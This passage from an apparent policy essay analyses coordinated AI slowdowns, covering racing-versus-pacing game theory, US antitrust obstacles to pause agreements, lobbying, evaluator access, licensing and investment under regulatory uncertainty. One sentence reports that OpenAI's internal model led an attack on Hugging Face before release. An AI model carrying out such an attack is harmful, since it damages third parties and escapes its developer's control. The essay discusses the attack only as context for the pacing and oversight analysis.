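- **Intermediate hazard (0.1 to 0.3):** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **High hazard (above 0.3):** pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. A company slightly ahead of a rival that always races would do better to stay on the threshold for a while, because the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up.

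This makes public statements like those by Hassabis and Amodei more useful than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If each company can see what the other does and believes the other will respond, common knowledge that both would rather slow down can move them from the racing equilibrium to the one where both slow down. When the hazard is low, both companies prefer to race, so common knowledge of their preferences can't help.

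A company may also lose little by testing a rival's intentions. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces, both stay safe. If it keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start. A company that is sure its rival will race won't try this, because it would still lose something.

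Cooperation for profit isn't necessarily safe, either. When a company's own progress raises its profit quickly enough, there are equilibria in which both companies earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than they would by pacing.

### Faster safety research, patience and large leads

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less speed to stay safe. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, they give up a fifth of their full speed instead of half, and the cut-offs fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12. Companies facing a hazard of 0.05, who would previously have been in deadlock, can now pace. At a hazard of 0.15, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

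The discount rate *r* doesn't affect these cut-offs because it cancels out of the comparison. It matters when the hazard grows as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. Patient companies are then more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race.

Even companies that prefer pacing won't wait indefinitely. At a hazard of 0.15, two level companies above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.52 units of time, and would otherwise race. A leader on the threshold would also refuse to wait if its lead exceeded about 0.34, which is a third of a unit of time at full speed. Pacing in this model means letting the other company draw level, whereas Amodei wants companies to keep their commercial advantage while they slow down. The model therefore doesn't test his plan directly, but it suggests why a company with a large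 lead might reject a slowdown that lets its rivals catch up.

### Hidden models make cheating pay

In the analysis so far, each company sees the other's progress immediately. But real companies use models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when the capability starts to bring in profit and create danger.

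A company that breaks an understanding to slow down can now develop at full speed for a period *L* before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* until a disaster ends the race.

At a hazard of 0.15, cheating in the example is worth 4 − 1.78*e*^(−0.25*L*), where *L* is the lag. This equals 2.22, the value of an open race, when there is no lag, and approaches 4, the value of a free run, as the lag grows. Once the lag exceeds about 0.68 units of time, cheating is worth more than 2.5, the value of pacing, and no threat of a later race can keep the companies at a safe pace.

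As the hazard rises, pacing can continue despite much longer lags in seeing rivals' progress. The longest lag at which it still works is about 1.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.2 and three units at 0.25. From 0.3 upwards, it works with any lag. Below 0.1, the companies would rather race, so even perfect transparency wouldn't help. An outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress before release.

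The model probably exaggerates the reward for cheating by assuming that a hidden capability is harmless until the company deploys it. But OpenAI's internal model led the attack on Hugging Face without going on sale. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, a cheater would face the danger before earning anything from them.

Detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help when companies doubt each other. In the July model by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that stops can't start again, its rival learns about the stop after a random delay, and some companies would never stop. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will soon follow. But it also makes it more attractive to keep going until there is proof that the rival has stopped.

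In one numerical example, each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, but the hazard is so high that even this little trust can be enough for an agreement to stop. If news about the rival takes three units of time to arrive on average, the companies can agree to stop on a set date. If it takes two, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and they race until disaster. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement, even though a large improvement would strengthen it.

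### When a moratorium suits two states

Governments face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

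Two states each decide once whether to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, which harms both states by *C*. This risk disappears if the winner paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

Consider two equally capable states in the paper's first setting, where the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part.

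1. **If both pause,** each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5.
2. **If one races while the other pauses,** its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls below 0.5 once *C* is greater than about 1.6. A state that expects its rival to pause will then pause too.
3. **If the rival races,** pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win. Pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is greater than about 8.9.

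If the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as they are at Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate level of hazard. A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds, and so does more uncertainty about who will win. Doubling the paper's measure of that uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

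Roussel and colleagues find that a state far ahead may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. Their 15 percent is an assumption drawn from surveys of researchers, and the states in their model can't respond to each other over time. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how much strategic advantage a government would give up.

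### Why growing compute shortens a pause

Even if two states want a pause, they may not be able to sustain it for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to be absorbed as the gap closes.

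Suppose both countries stop capability research for 36 months but computing power keeps doubling every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the lagging country starts a secret programme, the faster it would close the gap. It would take 12 months if the programme began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to discover a later programme and restart its own research.

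In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, both race. A country will therefore keep the agreement as long as the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent, because at 32 percent it would get an average of about 2.5 from breaking it (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). The less time a country has to respond, the more intensive monitoring must be to reach that threshold. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

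With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring becomes too expensive when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Committing the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more. If computing power grows faster, doubling every three months, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

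The dates are illustrations, since Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of their real size. More generally, as long as computing power grows during a pause, breaking the agreement gets quicker. By the same logic, an agreement that also froze computing power would prevent this.

When rivals are close, the follower catches up even sooner. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement couldn't start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. American developers are usually only a few months apart, which suggests that a pause among them would need faster monitoring than one between countries whose programmes differ more. But a government can inspect companies under its own jurisdiction more easily than it can inspect another state.

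A pause is also hard to enforce when the danger is very high. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, a leader that catches the follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and monitoring can't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and at the baseline cost the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

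### More companies, unknown danger and foreign rivals

With more than two companies, one that refuses to slow down can endanger all the others, since the most capable company sets the frontier. But having more companies doesn't necessarily prevent coordination. Fudenberg and Koh note that one result of their July model holds for any number of companies. If every company sees each stop immediately and knows that the others are rational, none develops beyond a certain limit, though real companies don't have that information.

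The companies' incentives may also get worse as their number grows, as in Gan's model of racing companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for an industry with a fixed pool of resources. When more companies share the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that, above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

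The assumption that both companies know the hazard is harder to defend. In the worked example, a company that estimates the hazard at 0.05 wants to race and one that estimates it at 0.15 wants to pace, even if their businesses are identical. An agreement between them would fail even if both were honest and judged their own interests correctly. The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real developer does.

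The rate of safety progress may also depend on what the companies do. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, which implies that some safety research has to wait for more capable models. If so, stopping early would slow the advance of both the threshold and the frontier, and companies would gain less from a pause than the model predicts.

A foreign competitor can undo the safety gains of a domestic slowdown. In Gan's model of two countries, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both race. Capping monthly risk only in the leading country raises it to 97 percent. Requiring the leader's researchers to use models that are some months old, which resembles the waiting period Amodei proposes, raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and give the follower's less safe programme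 time to catch up.

Other domestic limits still help. If the leading country puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety throughout, the probability falls to 41 percent and the country keeps its lead. But that figure holds only if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it also completes its takeoff, the probability is 86 percent.

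## Why companies ask governments to impose the rule

Companies that would all gain from slowing together could in principle sign a contract to do so and sue anyone who broke it. By June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had come close to proposing such a contract, writing that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that the company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing one.

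### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust (competition) law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever justification the companies offer.

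In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily hold agreements to limit output illegal without examining their actual effects, because they are so likely to harm competition. It made an exception for sports leagues, which can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but the football limits still failed under the rule of reason. A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well class it as a limit on output. AI companies would struggle to claim the sports exception, since they already make models without agreeing on rules.

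Safety is a doubtful defence to an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act rests on the assumption that competition gives better results, so a company can't escape it by arguing that competition is too dangerous in its industry.

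Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any sale. Antitrust law doesn't easily account for this hazard externality. Under the rule of reason, it is much harder for a company to argue that its customers should get a worse or later product for the sake of everybody else than to argue that they get a better one.

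The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already looked at how antitrust policy could make room for safety cooperation, and the 2026 article applies the analysis to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

- **Each company decides for itself, under public pressure.** This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It also achieves little.
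- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor,** who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- **The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other.** This is the riskiest version, since they have promised to restrict supply.

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating. But these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

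A company might not sign a pause agreement even if it expected to win an antitrust suit, because it would have to pay triple damages if it lost. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to. An investigation can itself be a deterrent, like the one four carmakers faced in 2019 after agreeing to emissions limits with California.

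### Why lobbying together is safer

US antitrust law allows the same companies to ask together for a law that imposes the pause. Courts call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, decided in 1961, a group of railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint efforts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the aim is to damage competitors. In the second, decided in 1965, it confirmed that the protection also covers lobbying executive officials.

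The antitrust protection for lobbying doesn't cover sham petitions, which companies file to burden a competitor with the proceedings rather than to win them. It also doesn't cover a private restraint that companies use to back up their request. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though the city had raised the fees. By the same reasoning, AI companies may lobby together for a compulsory pause, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they staged a joint pause to press Congress for one.

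If Congress passed such a law, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because a company that obeys a binding legal requirement isn't conspiring with its competitors. A slowdown that might be illegal as a private agreement can therefore be legal if the government requires it. This gives companies a reason to go to the government even if they trust each other completely, so their calls for regulation are weaker evidence of their motives than admirers or critics tend to assume.

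### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

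The complaint relies mostly on public evidence. It cites the favourable responses of Altman, Musk and Hassabis to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and the July statement by employees of frontier developers, which mentions the competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement, so their complaint closely follows the distinction the Supreme Court has drawn. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to companies asking for an antitrust exemption.

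An antitrust case against the companies would have an obvious weakness, because nobody has produced an agreement. None of the four executives publicly promised a particular speed or date, and much of what Amodei wrote was a request to governments. But courts can infer an agreement from what competitors say and do. A public statement that leads rivals to expect restraint can help companies move from racing to pacing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a plaintiff would also want to quote it as evidence of an agreement. Amodei calls Anthropic's November measures "voluntary and unilateral", which is also the safest legal description of them.

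By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two positions are compatible, because a company can invite evaluators in, publish safety research or delay its own training without anyone's permission, while a joint limit on pace needs legal protection.

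Some requests seem to have gone further than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had tried earlier in the year, before the essay appeared, to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence policy bill.

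Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the companies' request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together outside antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. The administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", meaning using safety to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

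Ferguson's objection is weaker than it looks. A company that wanted a joint slowdown would ask for a law and, because laws take time, for an antitrust exemption that let it coordinate with rivals until one arrived. Trump had rejected the calls for regulation in September, which made an exemption more attractive. But a company that wanted a cartel would also ask for one. Competitors that agree to slow down can all spend less on computing power and researchers, even if the technology is safe. An exemption would also let the companies write the terms themselves. Cigarette makers asked for antitrust protection in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and they too had commercial reasons to want their rivals bound.

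Supporters of legal change mostly want a limited one. Felstead opposes a general exemption and argues for a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion. An earlier Lawfare article suggested copying the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the law is less strict than the dispute suggests and that existing legal routes leave companies more room for collective safety work.

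In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection from antitrust law. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption but favour guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting the agencies weigh competition against safety, since they have no expertise in safety and could soon face demands to weigh other social goals too. A third wanted government to regulate developers in advance because their own incentives don't make them careful. The Chamber didn't publish the experts' names or a count of their answers, so the answers show the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is.

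### What guidance would leave out

The guidance experts have in mind includes business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the Justice Department, but it doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

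Another option is a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which companies know that the agencies will not challenge them. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors in February 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, several experts asked for safe harbours to return, one of them because lawyers like having bright-line rules to cite to their clients.

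The usual antitrust safe harbours would do little for a pause. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the antitrust agencies to protect collaborations whose members together hold up to 20 percent of the market, or 25 percent for joint research. The companies a pause would need to include hold far more than that, and an agreement that left out enough of them to qualify would not slow frontier development. ICLE also wants favourable rule-of-reason treatment for safety standards that are open to everyone on equal terms. That proposal is more relevant to a pause, but it covers how companies build models rather than how fast they build them.

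The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours specifically for AI safety and cybersecurity, including information sharing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants them for AI evaluation and for information about misuse. But its submission, a16z (2026), says that sharing plans for future output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". Companies in a pause would need to know such plans, specifically whether and when a rival is about to train a larger model.

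### What a government adds to an agreement

Companies that were legally allowed to coordinate a slowdown could still break the agreement. With Gan's baseline numbers, a company that breaks a joint slowdown gains about 0.6 times the value of its continuing business, so a fine would have to be at least that large to deter it. If the regulator caught only half of the companies that cheated, the fine would have to be 1.2 times that value, more than the business is worth. Few legislatures would impose such a fine, so a regulator would probably need inspectors who can find a training run early and the power to stop it.

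Unlike an exemption, a law also binds a company that refuses to sign an agreement. This matters because a single holdout at the frontier can keep all the others in danger.

A government can enforce such a rule only within its own borders. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei has ranked by difficulty the agreements that the United States might reach with China and other authoritarian states. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Agreed testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But no government stood above the parties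 to enforce those treaties. A speed limit between states would depend on the same monitoring and threats of retaliation as a private agreement between companies.

### When a pause starts and ends

According to the Anthropic Institute, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett's scheme specifies the first two. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and reduce the danger, and resume once they meet safety thresholds they set beforehand.

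A fixed period, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, is simpler than a safety threshold. Anyone can check whether it is over, and a company can plan around the date. But the date isn't tied to the danger, so the pause may end too early or continue for no reason. A safety threshold ties the pause to the danger, but it leads to arguments about whether a model has met it.

Those arguments are why it matters who decides whether the problem is solved. If only the company with the failed model had to stop, its rivals would want a strict judge. Once they have stopped too, every company loses money until someone declares the problem solved, so a committee of companies would be tempted to declare it early. The committee could also wait too long if the companies value the savings from a joint pause more than the progress they give up. A public regulator has neither interest, although companies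 can lobby it. It can also use one company's test results to decide whether another must pause, without creating an agreement between them.

### What embedded evaluators can check

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the alignment of finished models. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

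People with that kind of access can check dated, concrete promises well. They can see whether pretraining began before January, whether researchers used a new model during its 14-day wait, and whether the company ran the safety tests it reported. With access to computing records, they could also estimate how much of its computing power the company spends on capability research, though they would have to judge which experiments count as capability research.

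The pace of progress itself is harder to verify. A researcher may find a better training method through small experiments that look like routine work, and the company may not know how much it gained until it trains the next large model. Evaluators with access to the company can confirm that a model passed its alignment tests, but if nobody has tests that reliably detect a dangerous model, they can't confirm that the model is safe. They may also miss a project that the company runs with contractors or on computers they don't know about, and they can't inspect a company that doesn't let them in.

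Evaluators can deter hidden cheating only if they report it to someone who will respond. But if METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and told each what the other was training, it would be passing on the kind of innovation plans that antitrust lawyers least like competitors to share. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by reporting to a regulator, which can act on the information without giving it to another bank. Evaluators could do the same by reporting to a government agency.

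### Accord, safe harbour, licence and statute

The White House accord, a safe harbour, a licensing system and a statute with thresholds differ on all these points. A licensing system requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model, while a statute with thresholds lets it go ahead until it crosses a limit set in advance by law.

| | Voluntary accord | Safe harbour | Licence | Statute with thresholds |
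|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for racing | Bad publicity | Whatever the members' contract provides | Loss of the licence, fines | Fines, a blocked training run or release |
| Companies that refuse to join | Free to race | Free to race | Covered | Covered |
| Inspection | On terms each company accepts | On terms the members agree | A condition of the licence | Compulsory if the law provides for it |
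| Trigger and end | None for pace in the White House accord | Members negotiate them | Regulator decides case by case | Law sets them, regulator applies them |
| Antitrust risk | Low if it contains no limit on output | Low with the agencies, but private plaintiffs can still sue | Little for companies that comply | Little for companies that comply |

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Compulsory audits would give a regulator much of the inspection it needs, but the accord would still need a limit on the pace of AI development for the regulator to enforce.

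The last two columns overlap in practice, and Amodei's November outline draws on both. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called in June for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A licence works better for a danger that nobody foresaw, because the regulator can refuse approval without waiting for Congress to set a new limit.

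The same discretion worries opponents. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he predicted long queues for testing and approving models, and said the United States would fall behind because China would not adopt the same constraints. A threshold statute can shorten the queue, because a company whose model is clearly below the threshold doesn't have to wait for an official to confirm it, but it doesn't remove the advantage Sacks expects China to gain. For a developer that has already committed billions of dollars to data centres, having a known limit instead of an open-ended wait can matter as much as how strict the limit is.

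## What predictable rules are worth to a company that invests heavily

Frontier developers pay for chips and data centres long before they know how the law will allow them to be used, and they can't get most of the money back if the law turns out to be unfavourable. Economists have studied this kind of decision since about 1980, and their work explains when a company should want the government to settle the rules early and when it should prefer to wait and see.

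### Why waiting has value

Business schools teach companies to invest whenever the expected returns at least equal the cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) showed that this rule fails when a company can postpone the spending but can't undo it.

Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100 today, a profit of $300. But a company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect a profit of $386 in today's money. It loses a year's income, but it never gets stuck with a factory that earns $50 a year. Building now uses up the option to wait, so Pindyck adds that option's $386 value to the cost of the factory. This brings the cost to $1,186,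 more than the factory is worth.

The effect can be large. In McDonald and Siegel's simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a company with ordinary prospects sometimes did best to wait until an investment's benefits were twice its cost.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, had already worked out a general rule in a 1983 paper. In the working-paper version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), the rule is that a company should invest only if delay costs more than the chance that it will regret investing, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect the decision, because a company that waited can still invest when good news arrives. The rule therefore holds even for investors who enjoy risk. Bernanke added that uncertainty delays investment only if waiting is likely to reduce it soon. Pindyck and Avinash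 Dixit turned this line of research into a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, in 1994.

### A data centre under two possible laws

Suppose a data centre costs 10. It will return 16 if the law on AI development is lenient. If the law is strict, it will return only 4, because the company could use it to serve customers but not to train better models. The company thinks the two laws are equally likely and will find out in a year which one applies.

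- **Building now** is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 − 10 = 0.
- **Waiting a year** means building only under the lenient law. At a 10 percent discount rate, that is worth 0.5 × (16 − 10) / 1.1 = 2.73.

Suppose the government offers to settle the matter today with a known rule somewhere in between. A company that can wait should want this only if the rule leaves it a return above 12.73, because it would be giving up an option worth 2.73. A company whose rival would take the market in the meantime has no such option. It gets 0 whether it builds under uncertainty or stays out, so any known return above 10 is an improvement. A rule that left a return of 12 would make the racing company 2 better off and the patient one 0.73 worse off.

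The difference is even clearer if either law is still possible but the government announces today which one it will pass. Each company could then build only if the law will be lenient, without losing a year, and that option is worth 3. The patient company gains 0.27, since it already had 2.73. The racing company gains 3, or 11 times as much. Early knowledge of the rules is worth more to the racing company because it can't wait to learn them.

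Pindyck himself noted the exception that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to pre-empt its competitors. Frontier developers seem close to that case because a company that arrives late is less likely to lead the market, as in Gan's model.

A universal pause could restore the option to wait. If no developer could get ahead during the year Congress took to decide, each could delay building without falling behind, and each would be back at 2.73. A racing company could therefore want a short joint pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, as long as the pause ended with a settled law.

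The example assumes that Congress decides within a year. Suppose the chance of the strict law is one in four. Building now is then worth 3, and waiting a year is worth 4.09. If Congress needed five years to decide, waiting would be worth only 2.79, and even a company without rivals would build at once. As Bernanke argued, companies have less reason to wait when nobody expects the uncertainty to end soon.

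It also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, so a known return of exactly 10 is worth no more to it than a gamble with the same average. A company whose investors dislike risk would pay something for the certainty alone. A real developer could also sell some of its chips if the law turned out to be strict, but a strict law on training would lower what other AI developers would pay for them. Pindyck describes the same problem for the owner of a steel plant, who can sell it only to another steel company hit by the same fall in demand.

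### What studies of policy uncertainty have measured

Economists have tested whether companies invest and hire less when they can't predict what governments will do. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and policy, and checked it by having students read 12,000 articles. A rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 foreshadows a fall of about 6 percent in gross investment and 0.35 percent in employment. When the index rises, companies that depend more on government purchases cut investment more.

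Baker and his co-authors warn that these results don't prove cause and effect, because governments change policy in response to the economy. A recession can cause both the political arguments and the fall in investment. State elections avoid part of this problem because their dates are fixed in advance. Tulane University (2016) reported on work by Candace Jens, a finance professor there, who found that US companies cut capital spending by an average of 5 percent before an election for governor in their home state, and by as much as 15 percent if the race was close.

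The theory also predicts that uncertainty matters most where companies can't undo their spending. Gulen and Ion (2016) found this pattern among American companies in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, and Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo found it among Turkish ones in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey*. According to Szudejko's (2016) summary of Gulen and Ion's results, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*, a doubling of policy uncertainty is associated with a drop of about 8.7 percent in investment rates, and the effect can last up to eight quarters.

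Companies later make up some of the investment they lose to uncertainty. In the model in *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016), a company that expects a tax change of unknown size stops investing, then catches up on the projects it shelved once it knows the size. Irreversibility also doesn't necessarily reduce the capital a company holds in the long run. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) points out that a company that can't resell its capital invests more cautiously but also keeps capital it no longer needs, and either effect can be larger.

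The evidence for AI is only indirect. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk into four kinds of news and tested whether US stocks that move with each kind earn higher returns. Only one kind, labelled misinformation, gave a reliable result. Stocks that rose most with unexpected increases in this news earned about half a percent a month more than those that rose least, after adjustment for other risks. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen interprets an increase as a sign that AI policy had become clearer. Companies whose stocks moved with this news also invested more, which fits the theory. But more stories about a new law could equally mean that policy was in flux, and the returns are consistent with both interpretations.

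None of these studies looks at companies like the frontier developers, and there are reasons to expect such companies to behave differently. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* finds that policy uncertainty doesn't seem to affect investment by the largest fifth or so of listed companies. A company in a race may also keep building because it would fall behind if it waited, however much it would gain from knowing the law early.

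### Four things companies call predictability

When companies ask for predictable rules, they may want the same rules in every state, rules that last, rules with clear triggers, or rules that leave officials little discretion. A law can provide one of these without the others.

Uniformity across states spares a company from complying with many different laws, and it is a large part of the fight over federal preemption. But it has little to do with whether a company can predict the rules. A company could plan more easily around fifty different state laws that never changed than around one federal law that every new president rewrote. Anthropic doesn't seem to value uniformity above everything else. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while asking for a federal standard, and the federal law it now wants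 would let states add to it.

Stability means that the rule in force when a company orders its chips still applies when the data centre opens. Amodei asks for little stability in this sense. He compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, but writes that models may soon look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Governments might then need harsher measures than he proposes, he writes.

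Governments have their own reason to avoid promising stable rules. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a binding policy promise as an irreversible investment by the government. The more uncertain the future, the more the government gains by staying free to decide later. Rapid change in AI makes stable rules more valuable to developers, but it also gives governments more reason not to commit to them.

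Clear triggers let a company know in advance which of its models a rule will cover and what the rule will require. The compulsory tests that Amodei proposes would apply above a threshold of computing power, so a company could work out before buying any chips whether its model would be tested. Predicting whether the model would pass would be much harder.

When officials have discretion, the outcome may depend on who holds office and what they think of the company. In the same essay, Amodei wants the government to be able to block models only over the four risks that the tests would cover, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. By then Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over this kind of power.

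### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

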